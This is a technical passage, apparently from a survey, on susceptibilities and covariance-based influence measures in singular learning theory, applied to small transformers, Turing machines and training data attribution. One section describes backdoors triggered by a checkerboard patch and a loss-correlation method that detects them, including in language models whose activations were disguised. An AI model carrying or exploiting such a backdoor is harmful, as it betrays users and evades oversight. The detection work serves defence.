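The definition of χ uses the population loss, but even perfect samples would come from a posterior built on n training examples. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that the difference between the covariance under this posterior and its population counterpart tends to zero in probability as nβ goes to infinity and β goes to zero, which makes the estimator consistent. The choice β = 1/log n meets both conditions. Under a stronger condition on how large the losses and the perturbation can be, the average difference over datasets also tends to zero, which makes the estimator asymptotically unbiased. Neither result requires a nondegenerate minimum.

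The one-weight example shows why β must fall as n grows. The mean of n examples with variance 1 typically differs from the population mean by about 1/√n, which shifts the centre of the posterior. The posterior's width is 1/√(nβ), so the shift is √β times the width and becomes negligible only when β is small. With β = 1/log n, this ratio falls slowly, from 0.27 for a million examples to 0.22 for a billion.

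The theorem is also limited to the absolute difference and doesn't bound the relative error. In the one-weight example, χ equals 2/(nβ), which goes to zero in the same limit, so an estimator that always returned zero would be consistent in this sense. The actual agreement may be much better than the theorem guarantees, because steps within the proof compare the leading terms of the averages that make up the covariance.

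Several of its assumptions matter for real networks:

- The weights stay in a bounded region, and the prior is fixed in advance. In practice the Gaussian penalty has no boundary, and its centre w* comes from the training data.
- The loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Networks with rectified linear units generally violate this because those units have a kink.
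- If the observable is the excess loss, then wherever its average is small, its mean square over examples must be small too. This holds if the model can reproduce the true distribution, but Lau and colleagues consider it unclear how reasonable it is for real data.
- The perturbation only reweights examples that the training distribution can already produce. The earlier probe with x₂ = 0, an input that never occurred in training, falls outside the theorem.

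The theorem also assumes exact posterior samples. Elliott and Murfet explicitly set aside the errors from finite step size, finite chains and correlated samples. The extra heat from batch noise is another error of this kind. The table above lists these errors, and more training data does not remove them.

The link to the LLC requires w* to be a local minimum of the population loss, but Elliott and Murfet acknowledge in their primer that w* is only the point where training stopped. Suppose training in the one-weight example stopped at w* = 0.3 when the minimum was at 0. With nβ = 100 and γ = 100, the local posterior is centred halfway between them, at 0.15. The average loss under this posterior is lower than the loss at w*, so the LLC estimate is about −3.1, even though a true LLC can't be negative.

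The effect on susceptibilities depends on the observable. The response of the weight is still 1. The response of the excess loss should be zero by symmetry, but it is 0.15 per unit of h, only because training stopped early. A negative LLC estimate is a sign of this problem, but a smaller offset could distort the susceptibility without making the estimate negative.

### Which temperature describes a network?

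Singular learning theory makes its exact predictions in the limit of unlimited data. Vaintrob (2025), in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, accepts that this limit exists for any fixed network but doubts that real networks are anywhere near it. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the predictions can grow exponentially with the number of weights. Vaintrob concedes that worst cases often don't arise in practice, so this argument alone is not decisive.

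Vaintrob's other objection is that the limit depends on details too fine to matter. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has nonzero curvature at its minimum, so its LLC is 1/2. But at nβ = 100 the estimator gives 0.252, almost exactly the value of 1/4 for w⁴, and it gets close to 1/2 only when nβ is far above a million. So if a real network only approximates a degenerate solution, the theorem about the limit doesn't explain the low LLC that researchers measure at usable temperatures.

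Vaintrob gives two cases where the singular prediction seems to fail outright. In networks that learn modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock), a theory based on very wide layers predicts the statistics of the weights, and experiments support it. The leading term comes from a fixed contribution by each neuron, not from the geometry around one degenerate point.

The other case is factoring a matrix into two smaller ones. Singular learning theory makes a distinctive prediction when some of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it acts in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, many of these values fall off gradually, roughly as a power law. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction is then wrong even about how fast the free energy grows, though the essay omits most of the calculation.

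Vaintrob would therefore treat the LLC estimate as a heat capacity and χ as a susceptibility, both measured at a stated temperature. Hitchcock and Hoogland, by contrast, call the theory the correct one for neural networks because it properly accounts for degeneracy. But they also say their own experiments fall outside its setting, because their penalty does not confine the weights to a bounded region.

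The static response identity holds at every β, so the dispute doesn't affect it, but it does affect what a susceptibility means. If the singular limit is a good guide, β is a technical setting, and results should stabilize as nβ grows. If Vaintrob is right, different temperatures reveal different structure, and a result at one β may not hold at another. Researchers can check whether it does by repeating the measurement at several values of β, scaling γ in proportion to nβ to keep the balance between loss and penalty the same.

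SGLD's success on deep linear networks leaves the question open, because those tests use target matrices whose smallest singular values are exactly zero, the case where Vaintrob expects the theory to work. Repeating the benchmark with singular values that fall off gradually would be a more direct test.

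## How parts of a network respond, and what can be said of architecture

A susceptibility computed for a whole network shows how strongly the network would respond to new data, but not which parts would respond. Baker and colleagues therefore measured the response of one component at a time and compared the components. They aimed to recover a network's internal organisation from covariances, much as covariances revealed the walls in the Ising grid.

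### The loss as one component varies

Split the weights into v, the weights in component C, and u, all the others, so that the trained network is w* = (u*, v*). The component observable is

φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The Dirac delta δ(u − u*) restricts averages to the slice of weight space where every weight outside the component keeps its trained value. On that slice, the bracket is the excess loss, which measures how much worse the network gets as the component varies. The average excess loss on the slice, multiplied by nβ, is a learning coefficient for the component alone. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility of φ_C as a kind of rate of change of this coefficient.

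In a language model, an example consists of a context x and the token y that follows it, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Baker and colleagues call the per-sample susceptibility of φ_C the per-token susceptibility:

χ_xy = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L]

The response to a whole dataset is the average of these values, so they help to explain it. For example, head 0:1 (layer 0, head 1) had an unusually negative susceptibility to computer code. Spaces made up about 43,000 of the 163,000 code tokens, and head 0:1 responded to them 27 per cent more strongly than head 0:0 did. This explains about a third of the difference between the two heads' total negative susceptibilities.

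Context matters too. For head 0:0, the token "to" had a positive susceptibility in ordinary prose and a negative one inside LaTeX commands.

### Two chains and an unknown factor

A chain that varies all the weights never lands exactly on the slice, so φ_C requires weight-restricted sampling. One SGLD chain updates only v and keeps u at u*, while another updates everything. Writing ⟨ ⟩_C for averages over the restricted chain and ⟨ ⟩_all for averages over the other, the estimated quantity is

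χ̃ = −⟨(L − L(w*)) (ℓ_xy − L)⟩_C + ⟨L − L(w*)⟩_C ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all

The true susceptibility is χ̃ times Z_C/Z, where Z_C is the integral of exp(−nβL)π over the slice and Z is the same integral over all weights. This ratio is the posterior density at the slice, and the two chains do not provide it.

The ratio depends on the component but not on the token, so in a response matrix with a row per token and a column per component, it multiplies every entry in a column by the same number. Elliott and Murfet show that standardising each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, removes this factor exactly.

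Standardising also removes differences in overall response strength between heads, leaving only how each head's response varies across tokens. A value of zero means an average response for the sampled tokens rather than no response.

### Expression and suppression

When the standardised susceptibility is negative, changes to the component that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. Baker and colleagues conclude that the component helps to predict the token, and call this expression. When the susceptibility is positive, changes that make the token more likely tend to raise the overall loss, so the component seems to work against the token, which they call suppression.

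This interpretation considers only what happens on the slice. Rearranging χ̃ reveals another contribution:

χ̃ = −Cov_C[L, ℓ_xy − L] + ⟨L − L(w*)⟩_C (⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C)

The covariance describes the response within the slice. The product after it arises because new data also change the posterior density at the slice. This density term can be large even for a token unrelated to the component, because it depends on the effect of varying all the other weights.

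The density term can reverse the sign of χ̃. Suppose a network has ten weights and its loss is half the sum of their squares. The component is one of the weights, the prior is flat, and nβ = 100. On some token, the loss rises twice as fast as the average loss in every direction, so all ten weights help equally to predict that token. The covariance contributes −0.00005, which correctly indicates expression. But the density term contributes +0.000225, so χ̃ is +0.000175 and the component appears to suppress the token.

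Something similar may have happened in the transformer that Baker and colleagues studied. Its head 1:6 is an induction head, which helps to predict repeated sequences. Yet on tokens that complete such sequences in patent documents, its susceptibilities shifted towards positive values, which would indicate suppression. It is therefore safer to use the signs to compare heads on the same token than to decide what a single head does.

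### Sixteen attention heads

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Baker and colleagues used a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Unlike most transformers, it had no other processing layers. It learned to predict the next token on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text.

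They drew 20,000 tokens from each Pile subset they studied and computed a susceptibility for every token and head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately. This method finds the pattern across heads that explains the most variance, then the pattern that explains the most of the remaining variance, and so on.

| Principal component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Interpretation by Baker and colleagues |
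|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word segmentation |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Bracket matching |

The first principal component is nearly uniform across heads. Susceptibilities are broadly positive for word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, and negative for spaces and the starts of words. Baker and colleagues suggest this reflects an early problem in learning a language, which is finding where words begin and end.

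The density term offers another explanation. A single head is a small part of the network, so ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_C is nearly the same for every head. This difference mostly measures how much a general disturbance of the weights damages each token's prediction. A disturbance can raise the loss more on a confident prediction, such as the end of a long word, than on a guess about the next word. Standardising gives every head the same scale, so this shared profile across tokens would appear as a uniform first component.

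This explanation is incomplete. Baker and colleagues found only a very small correlation between a token's susceptibility and its loss, so the profile cannot simply measure how easy a token is to predict. Recomputing the matrix without the density term would show how much of the first component comes from that term.

The sampler's settings may strengthen the effect. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, so the loss confines the weights more tightly than the penalty only in directions with a curvature above 10. In flatter directions, the samples are close to the trained network plus random noise of the same size in each direction. However, the strong penalty helps the chain move quickly between independent samples in flat directions, where, at their step size of 0.001, its position loses most of its correlation with earlier positions within about seven steps.

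### How much the small components can bear

The second principal component separates the five heads in this transformer's induction circuit, which have positive loadings, from the other eleven, which have negative loadings. When a pair of tokens appears in a text and the first of them appears again, the induction circuit predicts the second. Heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 gather information about the previous and current tokens, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 use it to make the prediction. Some of the same researchers had identified these roles in 2024.

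The second component must be orthogonal to the first, which is nearly uniform, so it has to give some heads positive signs and others negative. Mixed signs are therefore not evidence by themselves. But eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and in both layers the analysis found the division that matched the known circuit.

The second component explains only 0.39 per cent of the variance in layer 1, but this is less negligible than it looks because the first component leaves so little to explain. If the remaining variance were spread evenly over the other seven components, each would explain 0.67 per cent in layer 0 and 0.12 per cent in layer 1. The second component explains about three times that share in both layers. The third explains only about one and a half times an even share of what the first two leave, and its link to bracket matching is also weaker. It includes three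 heads with a known role in matching brackets, but also head 1:4, whose role Baker and colleagues consider unclear.

They repeated the analysis on ten separate draws of tokens, and the loadings barely changed. This rules out the choice of tokens as the source of the loadings, but not an error in the samples of weights. All the tokens share those samples, so if a short chain wanders too far in one direction, it distorts the covariances of many tokens together, and that distortion could look like a principal component.

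The better evidence comes from three more transformers, trained from different random seeds. Their induction heads are in different positions (1:0 in one, 1:6 in another, and 1:1 and 1:3 in the third), yet in each the second component again had positive loadings on the induction circuit. The right heads would be unlikely to show up in all four transformers because of a sampling accident. An analysis of whole-dataset susceptibilities at 29 points in training also separated the induction heads from the other layer-1 heads, in components that explained 10.76 and 1.63 per cent of the variance. That check is less independent because it uses the same estimator.

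The results therefore support the claim that susceptibilities can separate known groups of heads in a small transformer. They are weaker evidence that susceptibilities can discover unknown groups, because Baker and colleagues could recognise the circuit from earlier work. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) instead groups tokens, and Elliott and Murfet explain that its procedure also subtracts each token's average across components. This removes any pattern that is uniform across components, which could otherwise obscure the differences between heads.

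Larger models need more computation because every component requires its own chain. Baker and colleagues spent about $2,000 to measure all 384 heads of a model with 410 million parameters at one point in training, and about $5,000 for a model with 1.4 billion. They don't expect principal component analysis alone to reveal the interesting structure in such models.

### Comparison with ablation

Researchers usually find out what a head does by ablation, removing the head's output and recording how the loss changes on each token. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between these changes and the susceptibilities for two heads, on code and on mathematics problems. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not.

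But a lack of correlation with ablation cannot show that the new information is about the head. Ablation makes a large change to one head, while a susceptibility describes small random changes and includes the density term. If the shared profile accounts for most of the variance in susceptibilities, it would hide a relation between ablation and the part that is specific to each head. Comparing ablation with the susceptibilities after removing their first principal component would be more informative.

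Baker and colleagues also checked whether heads with negative susceptibility on a token tend to raise that token's score directly through their output weights, and found no consistent relation. Expression and suppression in their sense therefore differ from the usual notions of prediction and suppression, which researchers define by a direct effect on the output.

### What the excess loss leaves out

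The excess loss has zero slope at the minimum, so the leading term in its covariance with a token's loss vanishes. A shift in the data can therefore move the best weights without producing a response at leading order.

What remains is smaller by a factor of about nβ. For a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, Elliott and Murfet derive

Cov[L, ℓ_z − L] ≈ (1/2(nβ)²) [Σᵢ (∂ᵢ²ℓ_z/λᵢ − 1) − Σᵢ (∂ᵢℓ_z/λᵢ) Σⱼ Tᵢⱼⱼ/λⱼ]

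where λᵢ is the curvature of the average loss in direction i and T contains its third derivatives. The sum with ∂ᵢ²ℓ_z compares the curvature of one example's loss with the average curvature. The sum with T depends on the skewness of the average loss, and vanishes if that loss is exactly quadratic.

Elliott and Murfet argue that the curvature sum contains no structural information, because it averages to zero over the training distribution. On this view, the excess loss of a quadratic model does not indicate which data matter, and the structure that Baker and colleagues observed is direct evidence of skewness.

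That conclusion holds if every example has the same curvature, as in the one-weight model. In general, the curvature sum is zero only on average across examples. The ten-weight network above has an exactly quadratic loss, yet its response differs between tokens because their losses curve by different amounts. So patterns in a response matrix could come from differences in curvature as well as from skewness. To show that skewness causes them, one would have to estimate the curvature sum and subtract it.

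### Programs with known structure

Researchers know only part of how a transformer works, which limits its use for testing the method. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to small programs whose workings are completely known. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table. For each combination of symbol and internal state, the table lists what to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

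They replaced each table entry with a probability distribution over the possible entries so that the weights could vary continuously. A table entry then corresponds to a component, and an input string to a token. The loss depends on the probability h_x that the noisy machine gives the wrong answer on input x.

The theorem concerns machines that accept some strings and reject others, and in which accepted and rejected strings pass through separate sets of states after the start. Snikkers and colleagues prove that the block of the response matrix pairing accepted strings with table entries used only for rejected strings has rank at most 2, so every column in the block is a combination of the same two columns.

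The proof is short. Changing an entry that string x never uses cannot change the answer on x, so h_x is zero everywhere on that entry's slice. With H for the average of h_x² over strings, the susceptibility reduces to

χ = ⟨φ_C⟩⟨h_x²⟩ + Cov[φ_C, H]

Only ⟨h_x²⟩ depends on the string, and it is the same for every table entry, so the two columns are the list of these averages and a column of ones. The separation in the program appears as low rank in the susceptibility matrix rather than as zeros. A table entry can therefore have a nonzero susceptibility to a string it never processes, for the same reason that a head can respond to a token it doesn't affect.

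Snikkers and colleagues tested this on machines that only read the tape and always move right. The task was to decide whether a string of up to three symbols contains an A, if it is made of As and Bs, or a 0, if it is made of 0s and 1s. Of about 30.5 billion candidate tables, 18,980,499 are correct. Counting tables that differ only in entries the machine never uses as the same table reduces the number of correct ones to 38,019.

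The two relevant blocks had ranks of 1 and 2 for one separated machine, and 4 and 5 for a machine that mixed accepted and rejected strings. Because h_x is exactly zero on the slice, the estimated blocks obey the same bound whichever weights the sampler draws, as long as all the components share one unrestricted chain. The low ranks therefore do not show that the sampling was accurate.

The converse is more informative because the theorem does not guarantee it. Among the 38,019 machines, a machine was separated exactly when some division of its states gave both blocks a rank of at most 2. However, a division can have low ranks even if the program does not follow it. One separated machine had low ranks for the division its runs respected, but it also had ranks of 1 and 2 for a division its runs crossed.

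Another theorem links symmetries of a program to symmetries of its response matrix. If exchanging A with 0 and B with 1 (and possibly relabelling some states) leaves the program's table unchanged, the corresponding exchange of rows and columns leaves the matrix unchanged. Checking the estimated matrix for this symmetry tests the sampler, because random errors would break the symmetry. On a scale from 0 (perfect symmetry) to 1, the estimates for five example machines scored 0.005 to 0.04 for symmetries the machine had and 0.19 to 0.30 for those it lacked.

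These results establish that program structure constrains susceptibilities in a system with exact solutions. The proof of low rank relies on entries that have no effect at all on certain inputs. Attention heads process every token, so a transformer could at best meet this condition approximately, and the theorem gives no bound for that case.

### Changing the architecture itself

All these experiments change the data and keep the architecture fixed. We cannot infer from a head's response to computer code how the network would respond to a weaker head or an extra layer. To measure that, we would have to perturb the architecture.

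Suppose a continuous setting a affects the loss L(w, a) and perhaps the observable φ(w, a), while the set of weights and the prior stay the same. The derivation of the static response identity then carries over with a in place of h, except that differentiating the integral of φ exp(−nβL)π also brings in ∂φ/∂a. The result is

d⟨φ⟩/da = ⟨∂φ/∂a⟩ − nβ Cov[φ, ∂L/∂a]

The direct term ⟨∂φ/∂a⟩ is the change at fixed weights. The covariance term accounts for how the posterior over weights adjusts. If the prior also depends on a, the formula gains the term Cov[φ, ∂(log π)/∂a].

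A gate on an attention head fits these conditions. The gate multiplies the head's output by a, so a = 1 is the existing network and a = 0 is ablation. Ordinary backpropagation gives ∂L/∂a for each sampled set of weights, so samples drawn at a = 1 are enough to predict the effect of reducing a slightly.

A model with one weight shows how this differs from ablation. Let the prediction be aw, where a is the gate and w is the weight, and let the target be 1, so L = (aw − 1)²/2. The observable is the prediction. At a = 1 with a flat prior, the direct term is 1 and the covariance term is −1. The total is zero because w grows to compensate when the gate weakens. Ablation changes the gate while holding w fixed, so it would include only the direct term.

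Under the local posterior, the penalty limits this compensation, and the total becomes γ/(nβ + γ). This is 0.91 at nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the settings Baker and colleagues used. The response measured at those settings would be close to the effect of changing the gate with the weights held fixed, so it would provide little information about how the network adapts.

The number of layers is discrete, and adding a layer also adds weights, so one can't take a derivative with respect to the number of layers. One could try to get around this by attaching a new block through a gate with continuous strength a. If s is the signal entering the block, the network passes on s + a f(s; v), where f is the block's output and v are its new weights. The network is unchanged at a = 0, and the block is fully present at a = 1.

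But the first-order response at a = 0 vanishes for an ordinary choice of prior. With the gate closed, v has no effect on the loss, so under the posterior v keeps its prior distribution and is independent of the old weights w. The derivative ∂L/∂a is the average over examples of g · f(s; v), where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal. Averaging over v replaces f with its prior mean. If that mean is zero for every input, as it is when the block's output weights have a Gaussian prior centred at zero, then the covariance of ∂L/∂a with any function of w is zero.

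The actual effect of the block can still be large. Suppose the prediction is w + av, the target is 1 and nβ = 100, where v has a standard normal prior and w a flat one. The posterior variance of w is then 0.01 + a². Its derivative at a = 0 is zero, yet opening the gate fully, to a = 1, raises the variance from 0.01 to 1.01. Integrating the derivative from a = 0 to a = 1 would recover the full change, but this requires new samples at each step, so samples from the undisturbed network are no longer enough to predict it.

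None of the experiments above tests the gate formula. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) also varies the data distribution and uses losses on datasets as its observables. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) changes the optimiser instead and measures the effect on a network's overall performance when training continues. It also notes that susceptibility estimates don't involve continued training, so they cannot show how much the response would vary between training runs. A test of the gate formula would therefore need several retrained networks at each gate setting.

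## Measuring the influence of training data by covariance

The samples used to measure how attention heads respond to new data can also help trace a network's behaviour back to individual training examples, a task called training data attribution. For example, one might ask which training images led a classifier to recognise a terrier. Statisticians use a covariance for such questions, and Kreer and colleagues compute it under the local posterior around one trained network. They call the result the local Bayesian influence function (BIF).

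### From recorded losses to influence

The method takes a set of training examples and a set of queries, which are the examples whose losses one wants to explain. At every draw of an SGLD chain, it records the network's loss on every example in both sets. It then computes the covariance, across draws, between the loss on each training example and the loss on each query.

The influence of training example i on query j is −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]. Multiplied by β, it is the rate at which the query's average loss changes as example i gains importance. An invented record of five draws shows how the signs work:

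| Draw | Query | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Example A tends to have a high loss when the query does. Their covariance is 0.02, so A's influence is −0.02, and increasing A's weight lowers the query's loss. Example B tends to have a low loss when the query's loss is high. Their covariance is −0.02, so B's influence is +0.02. At β = 1, deleting A should raise the query's average loss by about 0.02, and deleting B should lower it by the same amount.

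An example whose loss fluctuates a lot can have large covariances with many queries. To compare examples more fairly, Kreer and colleagues also divide each covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives correlations of 0.89 for A and −0.89 for B. But a correlation doesn't give the size of the predicted change.

Five draws would be far too few in practice. If two losses are unrelated, their estimated correlation has a random error of about 1/√N after N independent draws. The error is about 0.05 for 400 independent draws, and larger for the same number of SGLD draws because they are correlated.

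A language model has a separate loss for every token, so the same chain also gives the influence of each training token on each query token. In the language model Pythia-2.8B, Kreer and colleagues found high correlations between words and their translations ("She" and "elle"), between numerals and their spellings ("3" and "three"), and between related words such as "objectives" and "goals". These correlations suggest that the model handles related tokens in similar ways, but testing whether training on one token improved predictions of the other would require retraining.

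### The cost compared with Hessian-based methods

The main alternative to the BIF is EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer as a product of two much smaller matrices. It first fits and inverts these matrices, which takes compute that grows with the cube of a layer's width, and then uses them to score pairs of training examples and queries. EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers, and some of its error remains no matter how much data it uses for the fit. The BIF works with any differentiable network and has no fitting stage, but every draw requires running the network on all the training examples and queries.

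Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on the Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries. For the largest models, the BIF was about a hundred times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. This setting favours the BIF, because its 2,000 draws required about 836,000 sequence evaluations, while EK-FAC first had to be fitted to a million examples from the Pile. EK-FAC can reuse that fit for later queries, so its disadvantage shrinks as the number of queries grows. With a small image classifier and 10,000 queries, EK-FAC was about five times faster.

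The timing test also didn't measure accuracy. When Kreer and colleagues asked which of the 400 sequences most influenced a passage about an assistant's objectives, neither method returned sequences that a person would recognise as relevant. The BIF's top results mostly shared common tokens with the passage.

### The retraining tests

To test an attribution method, researchers retrain a network on many random subsets of its data. For each subset, the method predicts a query's loss by adding up the influences of the examples in that subset. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, so 1 means the method orders the subsets perfectly and 0 means no rank correlation.

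Kreer and colleagues retrained ResNet-9, an image classifier with about 2 million weights, on 100 random subsets of the CIFAR-10 training set and used all 10,000 test images as queries. They compared the BIF with EK-FAC and two methods that need less computation. GradSim takes the dot product of two examples' gradients, and TRAK compares compressed gradients after correcting for curvature.

The BIF scored slightly below EK-FAC on larger datasets, within the margin of error, and slightly above it on smaller ones. Both consistently beat GradSim and TRAK, though TRAK normally averages over several trained networks and here used only one. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the BIF may do better on small datasets because it captures more than the curvature at w*, but they can't rule out that EK-FAC's approximations explain the difference.

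On language, the BIF did clearly worse than EK-FAC and GradSim. The test was to fine-tune Pythia-14M, a much smaller model, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. The BIF's best score after a wide search over sampler settings was 0.110, against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for GradSim. On CIFAR-10, the sampler settings mattered little as long as the chains converged.

The BIF scored only about half as much as GradSim. Kreer and colleagues attribute its low score to the sampling, and the comparison with GradSim supports them. Their penalty γ was 50,000 and nβ was 800, so the penalty confined the weights more tightly than the loss did wherever the curvature was below 62.5. In such directions, the leading term of the covariance is the dot product of the two gradients divided by γ, which ranks examples as GradSim does. A lack of information about curvature therefore can't explain the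 gap in scores. Another possible cause is that the chains varied only the attention weights.

The image results are also less conclusive than the comparison suggests. Scores varied substantially across the five repetitions of the experiment, but the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim agreed with one another within each repetition. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions generally miss part of the effect of removing data. A mismatch in training length may have contributed, because they computed influences on a network trained for eight epochs but retrained for only one.

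Another problem is that the score's formula, as Kreer and colleagues write it, ranks the queries against each other within each subset. Some images are harder than others regardless of the training data, so the score depends partly on whether the predictions happen to follow this difficulty. Ranking the subsets for each query would remove this dependence.

### The loss kernel

The covariance of two losses can be computed for any two examples, including ones outside the training set. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, use it to measure whether a network treats two inputs similarly. The loss kernel is the table of these covariances, K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(w; z), ℓ(w; z′)]. It extends the matrix that Iba studied for training examples to any inputs.

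If the loss is a sum of two parts that depend on separate sets of weights, the two sets are independent under the local posterior, so losses from different parts have zero covariance. Adam and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with a separate vocabulary for each. Covariances between addition and division problems were narrowly distributed around zero, while those within a task were much larger. A map of 10,000 problems showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for problems that divide zero, which always have the answer zero.

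This result fits the theory, but Adam and colleagues note that they don't know whether the transformer uses separate weights for the two tasks. The covariance could be zero even if the tasks share weights. For example, if two weights vary independently with equal variance, then w₁ + w₂ and w₁ − w₂ have zero covariance, although each depends on both weights.

They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, using 10,000 images it had not trained on. Images with highly correlated losses often shared a texture, colour, shape or subject. The map separated animals from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and the animals formed separate groups for dogs, primates, birds and insects. This arrangement broadly matches WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning and supplies ImageNet's categories. The kernel had no coherent structure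 before training. During training, the split between animals and objects appeared first, followed by finer groups.

Computing the kernel took three hours on four A100 GPUs. Its structure depends on γ. Adam and colleagues present the kernel as a way to find hypotheses, since a correlation between two losses doesn't establish its cause.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, used these correlations to detect when a network reaches its output in an abnormal way. Their main test case was backdoors, where an attacker has trained the network to misbehave if the input contains a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of a photograph.

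The method needs a small set of trusted inputs. For each new input, it treats the network's answer as the correct label and records the loss along an SGLD chain. If this loss correlates only weakly with the losses on trusted inputs, the method flags the new input. In tests on image classifiers, covering seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets, it had an average defence effectiveness rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also detected backdoors in language models in which attackers had disguised the internal activations.

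Keenan and colleagues explain this by the shape of the loss. They argue that a backdoor mainly uses directions in which the loss on trusted data is flat, because it must leave ordinary predictions intact. Ordinary inputs depend mostly on steep directions. The leading term of the covariance multiplies the two inputs' slopes in each direction and adds up the products, so it is small when the inputs depend on different directions. The detection results support using the covariance as a measure of similarity, but they don't test whether it predicts the effect of removing training data.

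### Influence at different stages of training

The local posterior exists around any checkpoint, meaning any saved copy of the weights, so one can follow influence through training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that it would change sharply when a network moves from one kind of solution to another. If a fraction π of the posterior is in one solution U and the rest in another solution V, the covariance of two losses is

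Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ] = average covariance within U and V + π(1 − π)(μᵢᵁ − μᵢⱽ)(μⱼᵁ − μⱼⱽ)

where μᵢᵁ is the average loss on example i within U. The last term is largest at π = 1/2 and for examples on which the solutions differ most. It can therefore produce a peak in influence, and if its sign is opposite to that of the covariance within the solutions, it can reverse the total.

Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to list the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. While it was learning the first distinction, the "dog" example helped it with "sparrow", since both are animals. Once it began separating mammals from birds, the "dog" example made it worse on "sparrow", and this harm peaked as that distinction formed.

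Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern in the losses over time. Lee and colleagues also removed examples only for short periods, and the loss changed most when the removal coincided with the predicted peak. This is good evidence that the measured influence was causal in the toy network.

It is weaker evidence for the two-solution explanation, because a chain that stays near one checkpoint may never reach the other solution, just as the Ising sampler got stuck in one magnetisation. In the toy network, an influence formula that doesn't involve a posterior split between solutions also gave the peaks and sign changes.

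In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that complete repeated sequences began to grow after about 128 training steps and peaked at around step 30,000. Other researchers had found that the induction circuit develops over the same period. Opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other very early in training and a harmful one later. In a separate small model, giving repeated sequences more weight sped up the induction circuit's formation more when it was done just as the circuit began to form than when it was done earlier.

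Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, warn that influence scores from different checkpoints are not directly comparable. The scores depend on the gradients, the curvature and the local posterior, which all change during training. A peak in influence could therefore reflect a wider posterior instead of a stronger link between two examples. Using correlations instead of covariances, as Lee and colleagues did for tokens, corrects for changes in the size of the fluctuations but not for changes in the directions the posterior covers. A change of sign is easier to interpret, because the sign at each checkpoint is a prediction about that checkpoint alone.

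Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing two versions of an example at the same checkpoint, using the same draws. They then check whether the difference persists through training.

### Reweighting examples and rewriting them

Their main experiments tested whether influential examples are good targets for intervention. They fine-tuned four language models on instruction-response pairs and measured how often each model declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the training examples by their predicted effect on declining. They then selected 2.5 per cent of the data from each end of the ranking and deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

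Deletion and doubling are the interventions that influence functions are supposed to predict. Their effects were weak and inconsistent, and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses so that they declined to answer had much larger effects. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions that each model then declined:

| Model | No rewriting | Random examples | Most helpful examples | Most harmful examples |
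|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.354 | 0.385 | 0.430 | 0.490 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.475 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.632 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.420 | 0.475 | 0.628 | 0.493 |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.469 | 0.502 | 0.597 | 0.633 |

"Helpful" and "harmful" refer to the predicted effect of the original response. Rewriting also made the models decline some questions they could have answered. In OLMo2-7B, the share of refusals that were appropriate fell from 77 to 71 per cent after rewriting the helpful examples and to 68 per cent after rewriting the harmful ones.

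To first order, rewriting a response changes the target by the influence of the new response minus that of the old one. The ranking used only the old response, so the gains from rewriting suggest that it found instructions whose responses matter for the behaviour, but they don't confirm its numerical predictions. Luo and colleagues used the BIF only to compare old and new responses, and found that the loss on the new response correlated more strongly with the loss on the target behaviour throughout training. The failure of deletion and doubling is therefore evidence against the EK-FAC predictions, but doesn't directly test the covariance.

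### Differentiating through the training run

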